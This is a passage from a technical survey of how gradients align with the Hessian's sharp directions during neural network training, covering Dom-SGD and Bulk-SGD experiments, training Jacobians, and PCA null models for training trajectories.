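Gur-Ari and colleagues also worked out an example by hand. It has two classes, whose inputs cluster around unit vectors μ₁ and μ₂ in d dimensions. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so they take μ₁ and μ₂ to be orthogonal. The model has no hidden layers, only a weight vector for each class, θ₁ and θ₂, and class y gets the score θ_y·x. If each cluster shrinks to a point, the loss is

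L = ½ log(1 + exp(−a)) + ½ log(1 + exp(−b))

where a = (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and b = (θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₂ are the margins by which the correct class wins.

The loss depends on the 2d weights only through the margins a and b, so it is flat along the 2d − 2 dimensions that leave both margins unchanged. The other two dimensions form the dominant subspace. Its eigenvectors are (μ₁, −μ₁) and (μ₂, −μ₂), where the first half changes θ₁ and the second half changes θ₂. The gradient always lies in their span because it is zero along every flat direction. After t steps with a small step size η, the gradient for θ₁ is close to (μ₂ − μ₁)/(2ηt), and the gradient for θ₂ is the negative of that. Each gradient descent step therefore widens both margins.

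Both eigenvectors in this example are easy to interpret. Moving along (μ₁, −μ₁) makes the classifier more confident on inputs from class 1. But each eigenvector consists of a class's average input and label, which anyone could get by averaging the data.

Simulations with 2, 5 and 10 classes gave similar results when the clusters had a small spread. The bulk eigenvalues were small instead of zero, and the gradient still moved into the dominant subspace. Adding a bias term for each class split the outlier eigenvalues into k − 1 large ones and one smaller one, which fits the kink in the real networks. The gradient then aligned with the eigenvector of the smaller one.

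The example doesn't explain why the gradient stays mostly in the sharp directions in real networks. A small gradient descent step changes the gradient from g to about (1 − ηH)g, which shrinks its components along sharp directions fastest, so the gradient should drift into the bulk. This can't happen in the example because the bulk is exactly flat, but the bulk of a real network isn't. Gur-Ari and colleagues also note that the approximation may fail over many steps, and they offer the model only as an illustration.

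### Class means

Papyan's account applies to full-sized networks. It starts by splitting the Hessian exactly into two parts:

H = F + E

F is the Fisher matrix, and E contains the curvature of the network's outputs, weighted by the remaining prediction errors. In VGG11 trained on MNIST, Papyan found that subtracting E shrank the bulk considerably, while subtracting F eliminated the outliers, which therefore come from F.

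Let γᵢₖ be the gradient that example i would produce if its label were k, and let pᵢₖ be the probability that the network gives to that label. Then

F = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ γᵢₖγᵢₖᵀ

This is the earlier definition of F with the average over labels written out. With ten classes, each example contributes one gradient for its real label and nine for wrong labels.

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, points out that this sum, unlike a covariance, doesn't subtract the mean of the gradients. That makes a large difference when there are many dimensions. Suppose vectors in 1,000 dimensions share a mean of length one, and each also has random scatter of about the same length, spread evenly over all the dimensions. Their second-moment matrix has an eigenvalue of about 1 along the mean and about 0.001 in every other direction. The eigenvalue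 along the mean is about a thousand times larger because the scatter is spread over 1,000 dimensions, while the mean lies along one direction.

The gradients γᵢₖ have several such means. Papyan groups them by the example's true class c and the hypothetical label k, and calls the average of each group a cross-class mean. Averaging these over the wrong labels for class c, with weights that reflect their probabilities, gives a class mean. The gradients for correct labels are close to zero by the end of training, so they hardly matter. With C classes, the rest of F accounts for four features of the spectrum:

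| Part of F | Directions | Feature of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the class means | 1 | The largest outlier |
| Differences between class means | C − 1 | The other main outliers |
| Differences between cross-class means within a class | Up to C(C − 2) | A small secondary group |
| Differences between examples with the same c and k | Very many | The main bulk of F |

For ten classes, that makes ten main outliers and up to 80 smaller ones. To test this, Papyan trained three kinds of image classifier on three ten-class data sets, with between 10 and 5,000 examples per class. The eigenvalues calculated from the class means alone came close to the measured outliers. In VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, Papyan also removed the parts of F one at a time. The ten outliers disappeared without the class means, the secondary group without the cross-class differences, and the bulk without the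 differences between examples. The secondary group lay below the bulk in this network, visible only on a logarithmic scale, but it formed a separate bump above the bulk in the last layer of an eight-layer network trained on MNIST.

The same structure suggests why the gradient ends up in the dominant subspace. With softmax, an example's hypothetical gradients, weighted by the probabilities of their labels, sum to zero. So the gradient for the correct label, times its probability, is minus the weighted sum of the gradients for the wrong labels. Once the network assigns a probability near one to the correct label of most examples, the total gradient is approximately minus a weighted sum of the class means, which are the vectors that produce the outliers. This derivation is weaker for the first 50 steps of training, when the network is still unsure about many examples.

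Within a layer, each class mean is approximately the product of the average error signal and the average input for that class. The sharpest directions therefore pair a class's typical input with its typical error. K-FAC loses some of this pairing, and Papyan found that its outliers were badly misaligned with those of the exact Fisher. Computing K-FAC's two averages separately for each class, instead of over the whole data set, brought the outliers much closer to alignment, especially in deep layers. It barely helped in the second layer of a CIFAR-10 network.

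### Real and random labels

If the outliers come from class means, changing the labels should change them even when the images stay the same. Gur-Ari and colleagues relabelled the MNIST digits as even or odd, and the number of large eigenvalues fell from ten to two. They also shuffled the ten labels at random, so that the network could fit the training set only by memorising it, and again found ten large eigenvalues.

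A large overlap between the gradient and the dominant subspace on training data is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything general. On test images, the overlap was large for networks trained on real labels but not for those trained on random labels, so held-out data is a sensible check when interpreting these directions.

The dominant subspace also reveals little that is new. The researcher already has the labels, and averaging gradients by label gives approximately the same subspace without computing any eigenvectors. Papyan recommends this as a way to save computation. For interpretability it is disappointing, because a search for the network's most important concepts mostly returns the classes used to label the training data.

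The sizes of the eigenvalues are more informative, because the labels alone don't determine them. Papyan found that in deeper layers of an eight-layer network, the average activations of the classes stood out more from the variation within classes and were closer to orthogonal to one another. This gives some idea of where in the network the classes become easy to separate.

The content of the sharpest directions can also change during training. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Papyan found that the cross-class means clustered first by hypothetical label and later by true class. The switch came around epoch 18 in ResNet50 and epoch 10 in VGG16, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. An interpretation of the sharp directions made early in training may therefore not hold at the end.

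### Decision boundaries

Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, propose a more specific interpretation that relates the Hessian's top eigenvectors to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier is undecided between two classes. For each input x, they compute the gradient of the loss with the network's own prediction as the label, then take the cosine between this gradient and each top eigenvector.

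The simplest case has five points on a line, in two classes, and a network that switches its prediction at two places. The Hessian has two outlier eigenvalues. Gradients near one switching point align with the first eigenvector, and gradients near the other align with the second. In two-dimensional data sets, the top eigenvectors also align with gradients along particular stretches of the decision boundary, with cosines close to 1 in absolute value. The controls, random directions and other Hessian eigenvectors, have almost no alignment with these gradients, and the cosines for random directions are around 0.01.

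The cosine also changes sign across the boundary, mostly because of how it is defined. The gradient is computed from the predicted label, which switches at the boundary, so the gradient reverses direction there. Random directions sometimes showed the same pattern faintly. Sabanayagam and colleagues treat the sign change as informative, but the main evidence is the size of the cosine.

We can expect large cosines near the boundary because of how the Fisher matrix weights examples. With two classes, an example that the network assigns to one class with probability p has weight p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary but only about 0.01 when the network is 99 percent sure. Uncertain examples therefore contribute much more to the matrix, unless the confident ones are far more numerous or have much larger output gradients. This also fits the same paper's finding that the top eigenvector corresponds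 to the stretch of boundary where training points of different classes are closest together.

The number of outliers can rise with the complexity of the decision boundary even when the number of classes stays the same. On a data set with three Gaussian classes, normal training produced two outliers, while starting from weights that had fitted random labels produced a more convoluted boundary and more outliers. Sabanayagam and colleagues measured this complexity as the share of all Hessian eigenvectors that align noticeably with the training gradients. This share averaged 0.055 after normal training and 0.156 after the random-label start. For networks that distinguish the digits 0, 1 and 7, the averages were 0.037 and 0.109. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a common measure of flatness, was misleading in both cases because it was smaller for the networks that generalised worse.

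The number of sharp directions reflects what the network has learned as well as how many labels it has. The individual eigenvectors are less consistent between runs. On a checkerboard data set, the top eigenvector covered almost the whole boundary in one run, but two eigenvectors shared it in another run that reached a similar solution. The complexity measure barely distinguished a boundary with a narrow margin from one with a wide margin. The experiments used small data sets, and the boundary was directly visible only in the two-dimensional ones. For the digits, Sabanayagam and colleagues had to judge the boundary from a two-dimensional projection of the images, which can distort distances.

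### When the classes are tokens

None of these experiments used a language model, and it isn't obvious what the classes would be in one. Literally, they would be the tokens in the vocabulary, since a language model is a classifier that chooses the next token. But with 50,000 tokens, Papyan's scheme allows for about 2.5 billion secondary directions. That is more than the number of weights in any version of GPT-2, so at most a fraction of those directions could appear as distinct outliers.

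Papyan's analysis also assumes that all classes are equally common, but a few tokens make up much of any text. Frequent tokens would probably dominate the means, and many rare ones might never rise above the bulk. A language model also can't become nearly certain of every next token, because most contexts allow several continuations, so the gradients for correct labels would not be close to zero. Papyan saw a mild version of this on ImageNet, where those gradients didn't form a tight cluster near zero, probably because training hadn't fully converged.

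The image experiments suggest a control for computing the sharpest directions of a language model's loss. Researchers could average the gradients for each next token, remove the span of those averages, and see which directions remain sharp. A direction that disappears probably reflects which tokens are common and how the model confuses them. One that remains sharp would be a better candidate for something the researchers didn't already know, such as a grammatical rule that applies to many different tokens.

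## Whether learning takes place in the sharpest directions

Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen in the tiny subspace that holds most of the gradient. If so, someone interpreting a network could ignore almost all of weight space. One can test the idea by training a network only within that subspace, and then only outside it.

### Removing one part of each update

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran this test on three small networks. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences from SST2, each labelled positive or negative. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of training, in which each step uses the gradient from a small random batch of examples, in this case 50.

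Song and colleagues measured alignment by

χ = ‖g_top‖ / ‖g‖

where g_top is again the part of the gradient g in the dominant subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues squared both lengths, so their f_top equals χ², and the same gradient gets a higher score from χ. A χ of 0.95 corresponds to an f_top of about 0.90, and the part of the gradient outside the dominant subspace still has 31 percent of the full length.

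Song and colleagues trained each network normally until a moving average of χ exceeded 0.95. They then continued training with either Dom-SGD, which projects every update onto the dominant subspace, or Bulk-SGD, which subtracts that projection from the update. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step of Dom-SGD, so out-of-date directions can't explain the results.

Dom-SGD stopped reducing the training loss and, over a long run, slowly increased it. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss about as well as ordinary SGD, although it discarded most of each update. At the switch, training accuracy was about 53 percent for the convolutional network and 69 percent for the transformer, so both still had plenty to learn. Dom-SGD also failed when cross-entropy loss replaced the squared error used in the main experiments, and in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8.

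Dom-SGD's failure is more informative than Bulk-SGD's success. It rules out ten specific directions, or two for the transformer, as where training makes progress from that point on. Bulk-SGD's success barely narrows down where that progress happens, because the bulk subspace contains every other direction.

### Alignment without learning

Song and colleagues traced the alignment to the randomness of the batches. When they switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which uses all 5,000 examples at every step, χ fell almost immediately from near 1 to near 0. In a different run, they switched from full batches to SGD, and χ jumped to near 1. The training loss changed smoothly through both switches. Two runs from the same initial weights, one with SGD and one with full batches, stayed much closer to each other than to their starting point. So the two methods took nearly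 the same path through weight space, even though their gradients pointed in almost perpendicular directions.

Smaller batches, which are noisier, gave stronger alignment with the sharp directions. Adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction to full-batch training also strengthened alignment. Noise can produce alignment without favouring the sharp directions because the curvature there amplifies any displacement the noise causes.

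A loss with only two weights is enough to reproduce all of this:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The loss L forms a long valley, with steep walls in the x direction, where the curvature is 1,000, and a gently sloping floor along y, where the curvature is 1. The x direction represents the dominant subspace. To imitate batches, each SGD step uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random, so that the average is L. The learning rate is 0.0001.

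At the point (0.01, 0.5), slightly up one wall, the gradient is (1000 × 0.01, 0.5) = (10, 0.5), so χ is 10/√(10² + 0.5²), or about 0.999. But x accounts for only ½ × 1000 × 0.01² = 0.05 of the loss, while y accounts for ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, for a total of 0.175. So y accounts for about 0.25 percent of the squared gradient but 71 percent of the loss that training could still remove.

With full batches, each step shrinks x by 10 percent and y by 0.01 percent. After 50 steps, the x part of the gradient has dropped from 10 to about 0.05, while the y part is still about 0.5, so the alignment is roughly 0.1. With SGD, the random term pushes x up or down by 100y times the learning rate, which is 0.005 when y is 0.5. These pushes keep x at a typical distance of about 0.011 from the valley floor, so (0.01, 0.5) is a typical point for SGD. The pushes shrink in proportion to y, so the alignment stays near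 0.999 for most of the run.

Dom-SGD can change only x in this example, so the loss cannot fall below the 0.125 from y. Bulk-SGD leaves x at 0.01 and reduces y, which removes almost all of the loss except the 0.05 from x. Song and colleagues propose that a real network's loss has a similar shape near the path of training, with a valley floor that descends within the bulk subspace. The distances they measured fit this proposal. Under Dom-SGD the weights stayed close to where they were at the switch, and with full batches they hardly moved, while under Bulk-SGD they moved about as far as under ordinary SGD.

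### When a step along the gradient raises the loss

It may seem odd that Dom-SGD fails even for a moment, since a small enough step against the gradient always lowers the loss. The explanation is that the steps aren't small enough for the steep directions once there is noise. Take a single eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, and suppose that the gradient along it is g and that the batch noise adds a random amount with variance κ². A step of size η then changes the loss on average by

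−ηg² + ½η²λ(g² + κ²)

The first term is the decrease in loss expected from the gradient alone, and the second is the increase from overshooting, which grows with both curvature and noise. The loss falls on average only if η is less than 2g²/(λ(g² + κ²)).

At (0.01, 0.5), the gradient noise is ±50 in the x direction and ±1 in the y direction. An SGD step raises the loss on average if the step size is above about 0.00008 along x or 0.4 along y. The learning rate of 0.0001 exceeds only the limit for x, so on average a step along x raises the loss by about 0.003 and a step along y lowers it slightly.

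In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) develop this argument for quadratic losses with any number of directions. They show that if the dominant eigenvalues are far enough above the rest, there is a range of step sizes in which dominant updates raise the expected loss and bulk updates lower it. They also show that when the alignment is low, steps above a critical size increase it and smaller steps decrease it. When the alignment is extremely high, it falls on average whatever the step size, so it settles somewhat below 1. It settles closer to 1 when the gap between the dominant eigenvalues and the others is larger.

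The theory fits the experiments well, but its assumptions are far from realistic. It assumes that the curvature never changes, and its results on alignment hold in a limit where the dominant directions make up a constant share of all directions, whereas in a real classifier they are a tiny fraction.

### The edge of stability

Alignment can also arise without noise. Full-batch gradient descent multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ at each step. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step carries the weights across the valley to a point higher up the opposite wall. In practice, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which researchers call the edge of stability.

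Song and colleagues trained the MNIST network with full batches and a learning rate of 0.1, which puts the threshold at 20. As the largest eigenvalue reached 20, χ rose sharply to near 1. The gradient was now large in the sharp directions because the weights were oscillating along them. Dom-GD, the full-batch version of Dom-SGD, failed again, and removing the dominant part of the gradient again did no harm. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that evaluates the gradient at a nearby point with higher loss to find flatter solutions.

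A high alignment could come from noisy batches, a large learning rate, or both, and a researcher can't tell which from the alignment alone. Neither cause has anything to do with the content of the training data.

Most large models train with momentum, which accumulates past gradients, and with Adam. In the MNIST network, χ for the updates was between 0.5 and 0.8 with momentum and between 0.05 and 0.5 with Adam, so these updates were not confined to the sharp directions. Projecting them onto the dominant subspace still stopped progress. To compare optimisers, Song and colleagues computed an effective learning rate for each subspace, which is how far the update moves against the gradient's component in that subspace, divided by the length of that component. The table gives the average rates over the transformer's first 1,000 steps of full-batch training.

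| Method | Effective rate, dominant | Effective rate, bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Training speed correlated with the effective learning rate in the bulk, not in the dominant subspace. Momentum raises the rate in the bulk because gradients that keep changing sign cancel, while small gradients that keep pointing the same way accumulate.

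### What the sharp part of the update does

The dominant part of the update does matter at the beginning of training. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, varied the step at which they switched an MNIST network to one of the two projected methods. When they switched to Dom-SGD at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50 and then stalled. Bulk-SGD was slower than Dom-SGD early on. The sharp directions are approximately class means, so the network may be learning a first, crude separation of the classes there, but Zakarin and Singh didn't test this.

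Training with Bulk-SGD from the first step worked about as well as SGD when the learning rate was small. A convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 42.0 percent test accuracy with ordinary SGD, and 42.3 or 42.4 percent when the ten sharpest directions were removed from its updates, depending on how much data was used to estimate the Hessian. With larger learning rates, the loss often diverged. In a fully connected network with a learning rate of 0.1, removing 20 directions reduced test accuracy from 40.8 percent to between 19.9 and 32.5 percent.

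Curvature explains the difference. Under SGD the largest eigenvalues rose and then levelled off, but under Bulk-SGD they kept rising, and the gradients grew as well. Song and colleagues had noticed that Dom-SGD lowers the sharpness and Bulk-SGD raises it faster than SGD does. The dominant part of the update therefore seems to keep the network in regions where the loss is flat enough for the chosen learning rate, even when it does nothing to lower the loss. This affects which solution training finds, so Song and colleagues' description of the alignment as "spurious" doesn't mean that these updates are pointless.

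The dominant directions may even affect generalisation. Zakarin and Singh trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with separate step sizes for the dominant and bulk parts of the gradient. Large bulk steps gave the lowest training loss, but the highest test accuracy came from settings that gave relatively more weight to the dominant part. The evidence is weak because the networks were trained on only 5,000 images and some settings that favoured the bulk did nearly as well on the test set.

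In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) scaled the dominant and bulk parts of each update separately in a transformer with two million weights, starting at step 4,000. Multiplying the dominant part by anything from 0.1 to 3 hardly changed how fast the loss fell, but larger factors produced more and higher spikes in the loss. Multiplying the bulk part by 3 made training much faster. Multiplying both by 3, which is the same as tripling the learning rate, made training diverge.

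Zhou and colleagues turned this into a training method, BSFA (Bulk-Space-Filtration-Accelerator), which shrinks the dominant part and enlarges the bulk part. With factors of 0.5 and 4, two image classifiers reached in 50 epochs the test accuracy that well-tuned SGD with momentum reached in 200. Language models with 72 million and 134 million weights trained about twice as fast as with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. These are the largest networks with evidence that the two subspaces play different roles. However, that evidence concerns training speed, and for models of this size they estimated the sharp directions indirectly.

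They estimate the sharp directions with a PCA of recent updates. Updates along sharp directions swing back and forth, so they vary much more from step to step than the small, steady updates in the bulk. In the small transformer, the leading direction found this way agreed closely with the one computed from the Hessian. POLCA, a method for splitting the loss curve along directions in weight space, filters out oscillating directions. A PCA of saved weights gives a very different result. Song and colleagues point out that in the two-weight valley, the main principal component of the positions is close to y, because the weights travel a long way in that direction.

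Similar evidence comes from local SGD, in which several copies of a network train separately for a few steps and then average their weights. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained four copies and averaged their weights every five steps. Again, the gradient at the averaged weights aligned with the dominant subspace, but the dominant part of the averaged step did not reduce the loss, and the bulk part accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

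The copies disagreed most along the sharp directions, so the differences between them gave an estimate of the dominant subspace without computing the Hessian. Removing the span of recent differences took out a substantial share of the gradient's dominant component in all three kinds of network, and nearly all of it in the transformer. At moderate learning rates, higher curvature pulls the copies back together faster, so curvature alone wouldn't make them disagree most along the sharp directions. The derivation works because batch noise is usually stronger where the curvature is higher, a relationship that Dimlioglu and colleagues take from earlier measurements. This relationship is also plausible because the covariance of per-example gradients is close to the empirical Fisher, which tends to resemble the Hessian.

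For interpretability, this means the sharp directions reveal less than "what the network is learning". They are the directions along which different batches of data produce different weight updates.

### Weights that training leaves alone

*Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) reports that a network can't learn if training is confined to "the bulk". This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding because the two groups use "the bulk" for different things.

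They treat the whole of training as a function that takes the initial weights θ₀ and returns the final weights. The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂(final θ)ᵢ / ∂(θ₀)ⱼ

Nudging the initial weights along an input singular vector of J and retraining shifts the final weights along the matching output singular vector, by the size of the nudge times the singular value. Computing J exactly is feasible only for small networks. Belrose and Scherlis used one with 4,810 weights and a hidden layer of 64 units, trained for 25 epochs on small images of handwritten digits.

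About 500 singular values were greater than one, some by orders of magnitude, so training amplified differences between initial weights in those directions. Belrose and Scherlis call the span of these directions the chaotic subspace. About 750 values were clearly less than one, and training partly erased differences in those directions, which span the stable subspace. Around 3,000 were extremely close to one, and their input and output singular vectors were nearly identical. These directions span the Jacobian bulk, and a perturbation of the initial weights along one of them appears almost unchanged in the final weights. In a bulk direction they tested, this held for perturbations of length up to 1,000.

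A direction is in the Jacobian's bulk if training leaves a displacement along it almost unchanged, and in the Hessian's bulk if it is not among the sharpest few. In the two-weight valley, with full batches and a learning rate of 0.0001, 20,000 steps multiply an initial displacement along y by about 0.14 and one along x by practically zero. Both factors are well below one, so both directions belong to the stable subspace and the Jacobian's bulk is empty. But y is the Hessian's bulk direction, and training makes its progress along it.

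The sizes of the two bulks also show that the findings are compatible. With ten classes, the Hessian's bulk in this network has 4,800 dimensions and the Jacobian bulk has about 3,000. At least about 1,800 dimensions of the Hessian's bulk must therefore lie outside the Jacobian bulk, and learning can take place in those dimensions.

Belrose and Scherlis confined training to parts of each subspace, which they fixed in advance instead of recomputing at every step. Training was effective with about 300 stable directions or about 1,000 chaotic ones. In the Jacobian bulk, it failed until they allowed about 4,000 directions, many of which necessarily lay outside the bulk. Earlier researchers had trained image classifiers in random subspaces with hundreds or a few thousand dimensions, so the success with 300 directions is not very surprising, but the failure with thousands of Jacobian-bulk directions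 is much more striking.

### Inputs, labels and the unused directions

The Jacobian bulk depends strongly on the inputs. The bulks of networks with different random initial weights overlapped much more than random subspaces of the same size. So did the bulks of a network trained on the real labels and one trained on shuffled labels. When Belrose and Scherlis replaced the images with white noise, very few singular values were close to one, and the bulk almost disappeared.

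Inputs alone could produce such directions, for example if a pixel is blank in every training image. A layer's gradient is a sum of terms ghᵀ, so an input that is always zero gives zero gradient for every weight attached to it. In this network, each blank pixel would contribute 64 directions along which training does not move the weights at all, whatever the labels. White noise has no blank pixels, so it would not produce directions in this way. Other regularities in the inputs, such as neighbouring pixels that always match, would have the same effect on combinations of weights.

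Changing the final weights along the Jacobian bulk had virtually no effect on predictions for ordinary test digits. On white noise, it changed predictions about as much as moving along the other subspaces did, and on digits with inverted colours the difference between the subspaces was much smaller than on normal digits. The bulk directions therefore help determine how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data, and that behaviour is partly left over from the random initial weights. An interpreter who examined only normal digits could reasonably call these directions unused.

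The labels affect the Hessian's dominant subspace far more than they affect the boundary between weights that training uses and weights it ignores, as the experiment with relabelled digits showed. That boundary therefore reflects the images more than the task. All of this evidence comes from a very small network trained on a very simple data set, and nobody has computed a full training Jacobian for anything close to a language model.

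### What the size of a gradient measures

The gradient along a direction measures how quickly the loss changes at the current weights, not how much loss training could still remove. If the loss is roughly quadratic, moving to the bottom along an eigenvector with gradient g and curvature λ removes g²/(2λ). In the valley this gives 100/2,000 = 0.05 for x and 0.25/2 = 0.125 for y, as before. Training can remove more loss along y, even though the gradient is larger along x, because the curvature along x is much higher.

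Even this corrected quantity applies only to one moment. Noise can restore the 0.05 along x within a few steps, so SGD may remove it thousands of times without lasting progress. To find out where a network learns, a researcher has to track the change in loss along each direction over many steps, or block updates along a direction and see whether training stalls.

Gradient size is still useful for finding where batches conflict, which directions limit the learning rate, and, in the first few dozen steps, where the loss is falling fastest. It is a poor guide to which directions carry a skill that the network is learning slowly. The leading singular vectors of a single layer's gradient have the same limitation because they are also ranked by size, and with a small batch the top ones could be noise.

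None of these experiments identifies what the network learns in the bulk. Training loss could fall under Bulk-SGD because the network learns general rules or because it memorises examples.

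## What the principal directions of a training run show

Blocking part of each update tests whether a subspace matters, but someone has to choose the subspace first. Alternatively, one can record a training run and use an SVD to find the directions. The recording is a matrix M with one row per moment in training. Each row can be a gradient, an update (the change in the weights between two moments) or a checkpoint (a saved copy of all the weights).

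In each term σuvᵀ of the SVD, v is a direction in weight space and u is its time course, with one number per row for how strongly that direction featured. The matrix can have hundreds of millions of columns, but for ten updates, we only need the 10 × 10 matrix of dot products between them, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values.

This decomposition groups weight changes by when they happen. Suppose one skill develops along direction a and another along b, so that the weights at time t are

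θₜ = θ₀ + c(t)a + d(t)b

If the second skill always grows twice as fast as the first, then d(t) = 2c(t), and every change from θ₀ is a multiple of a + 2b. The SVD finds only that direction, and no amount of data from this run would separate a from b. The method can separate two skills only if the ratio of d(t) to c(t) changes during training.

### Two thousand gradients

One informal experiment applied the idea to a small MNIST network. The experimenter trained it for two epochs, about 2,000 steps, and saved the gradient at every step. The full SVD crashed the computer, so each decomposition used the gradients from 400 random steps. Over ten repetitions, an average of 92.5 singular values (standard deviation 11.6) exceeded 10 percent of the largest. That is 4.6 percent of the 2,000 the experimenter would have expected if nothing interesting were happening. The experimenter hoped that the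 components might correspond to separate capabilities, or even to an agent's goals.

The count depends heavily on the cut-off. The experimenter estimated that a cut-off of 15 percent would have left about 40 singular values, and one of 5 percent about 200. Comparing the count with 2,000 also makes it look small, because a matrix of 400 gradients has at most 400 non-zero singular values, and 92.5 is 23 percent of that. Using 400 steps instead of 300 hardly changed the graph, so the true share of 2,000 may well be small, but the experiment didn't establish that.

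A reader pointed out that shrinking gradients could produce the same pattern. Suppose a run has 1,000 gradients, all perpendicular to one another, and the nth has length 1/n. They span 1,000 dimensions, but their singular values are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so only nine exceed 10 percent of the largest. The SVD would mostly reflect the start of training, when the gradients are longest.

Another suggestion was to compare the result with random matrices. Independent random vectors in a very large space are nearly perpendicular, so a matrix of 400 such vectors of equal length would have 400 nearly equal singular values, all far above the threshold. The MNIST gradients are clearly more concentrated than that. But random vectors are a weak null model for a ten-class classifier, because its gradients are known to lie mostly in about ten sharp directions.

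A more direct check, also mentioned in the discussion, is to replace each gradient with its low-rank approximation, retrain, and measure the loss. Song and colleagues' results suggest that training this way could fail even when the approximation is close, because the largest part of the gradient contributed little to lasting progress in their networks.

### A network whose algorithm is known

The same discussion included a report on a more informative case, a network that Neel Nanda had trained on modular addition. The network receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. Such networks often show grokking, in which they first memorise the training examples and much later suddenly generalise to new ones. Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the network's algorithm, which represents each number as an angle on a circle, at a handful of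 frequencies, and adds numbers by adding angles.

An SVD of 400 checkpoints gave only five singular values above the 10 percent threshold. The largest component seemed to be the memorised solution. It was spread over many frequencies, while the other four were limited to a few, and subtracting it from the network improved generalisation. This counts as a success for the method because the component matched an identifiable behaviour and removing it had the expected effect.

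The other four components were hard to interpret, even though the algorithm was fully known. The network used five key frequencies, so at least one of them had to share a component or fall below the threshold. Timing probably explains both results. The network memorised during the first 1,400 steps, built its general solution from then until step 10,300, and then removed what remained of the memorised solution. Memorisation therefore followed a separate time course, while the frequencies all developed during the same period. The person who reported this doubted that unsupervised linear methods would help much with interpretability.

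### Why a random walk looks low-dimensional

Checkpoints need a different null model from gradients, because each checkpoint is the sum of all the updates before it. Consider a walk that starts at (0,0,0) and takes one step of length one along each axis in turn, passing through (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) to reach (1,1,1). The three steps are perpendicular and equally long, so an SVD of the steps gives each direction a third of the total. A PCA of the four positions gives components with 68, 20 and 12 percent of the variance. The positions have a dominant component even though the steps have none, because neighbouring positions share most of their history.

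In a long random walk this becomes extreme. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that when there are far more dimensions than steps, the kth component holds a share of

6/(π²k²)

of the variance. This is the source of the 60 percent for the first component, and the first 12 together hold about 95 percent. The result doesn't require Gaussian steps or equal noise in every direction, as long as the noise covers many more dimensions than there are steps.

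The random walk's position along each component over time is also predictable. Over n steps, its position along component k follows cos(πkt/n), so the first component makes half a wave, the second a full wave, and so on. Plotting the second against the first produces a parabola. Since pure noise produces this smooth curve, seeing one in a PCA plot of training is not enough to show that the network set off in one direction and then turned towards a solution.

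Real training has a trend as well as noise. In theory, a steady drift dominates the first component and leaves the others looking like those of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found this pattern in ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, which they trained for 150,000 steps. Its spectrum generally matched that of a random walk, except that the first component was larger, especially near the end. A linear model matched a random walk less closely, because its later components flattened out as it settled near a minimum. Near a minimum, the slope of the loss pulls the weights back most weakly in low-curvature directions. Those directions therefore come to dominate a PCA of checkpoints, as y did in the two-weight valley.

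*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on token compression, compared its optimisation paths with a stricter null model, which kept the length of every step but shuffled the order and gave each step a random direction. For a model with 135 million weights, explaining 99 percent of the variance took 13.1 components on average, compared with 14.7 for the null model. For a model with 8 billion weights, it took 82.8, compared with 51.3. The smaller model's paths were therefore only slightly simpler than random ones, and the larger model's were more complex, although 83 components would seem very few without the comparison.

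### Grokking runs compared with noise

The most extensive attempt to interpret training directions is a series of 2026 preprints by Yongzhong Xu (not the Xu whose theorem concerns smooth activation functions). In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations in arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97. The models grokked four of the operations (a+b, a−b, ab and a²+b²) and never generalised on the other two. Xu trained models on each operation three times with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and three times without it.

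In a PCA of attention-weight checkpoints, the first component explained 68 to 83 percent of the variance, 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random walk. Another paper in the series, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), describes the random walks as synthetic paths with the same step lengths as the training run but random directions.

The comparison is sound, but a gap of many standard deviations is weaker evidence than it seems. In high dimensions, the share of variance explained by the first component of a random walk varies very little between repetitions, so even a modest excess over 60 percent can amount to many standard deviations. The null model also has no drift, whereas weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero. A result above the null could therefore mean only that the weights kept moving in the same direction.

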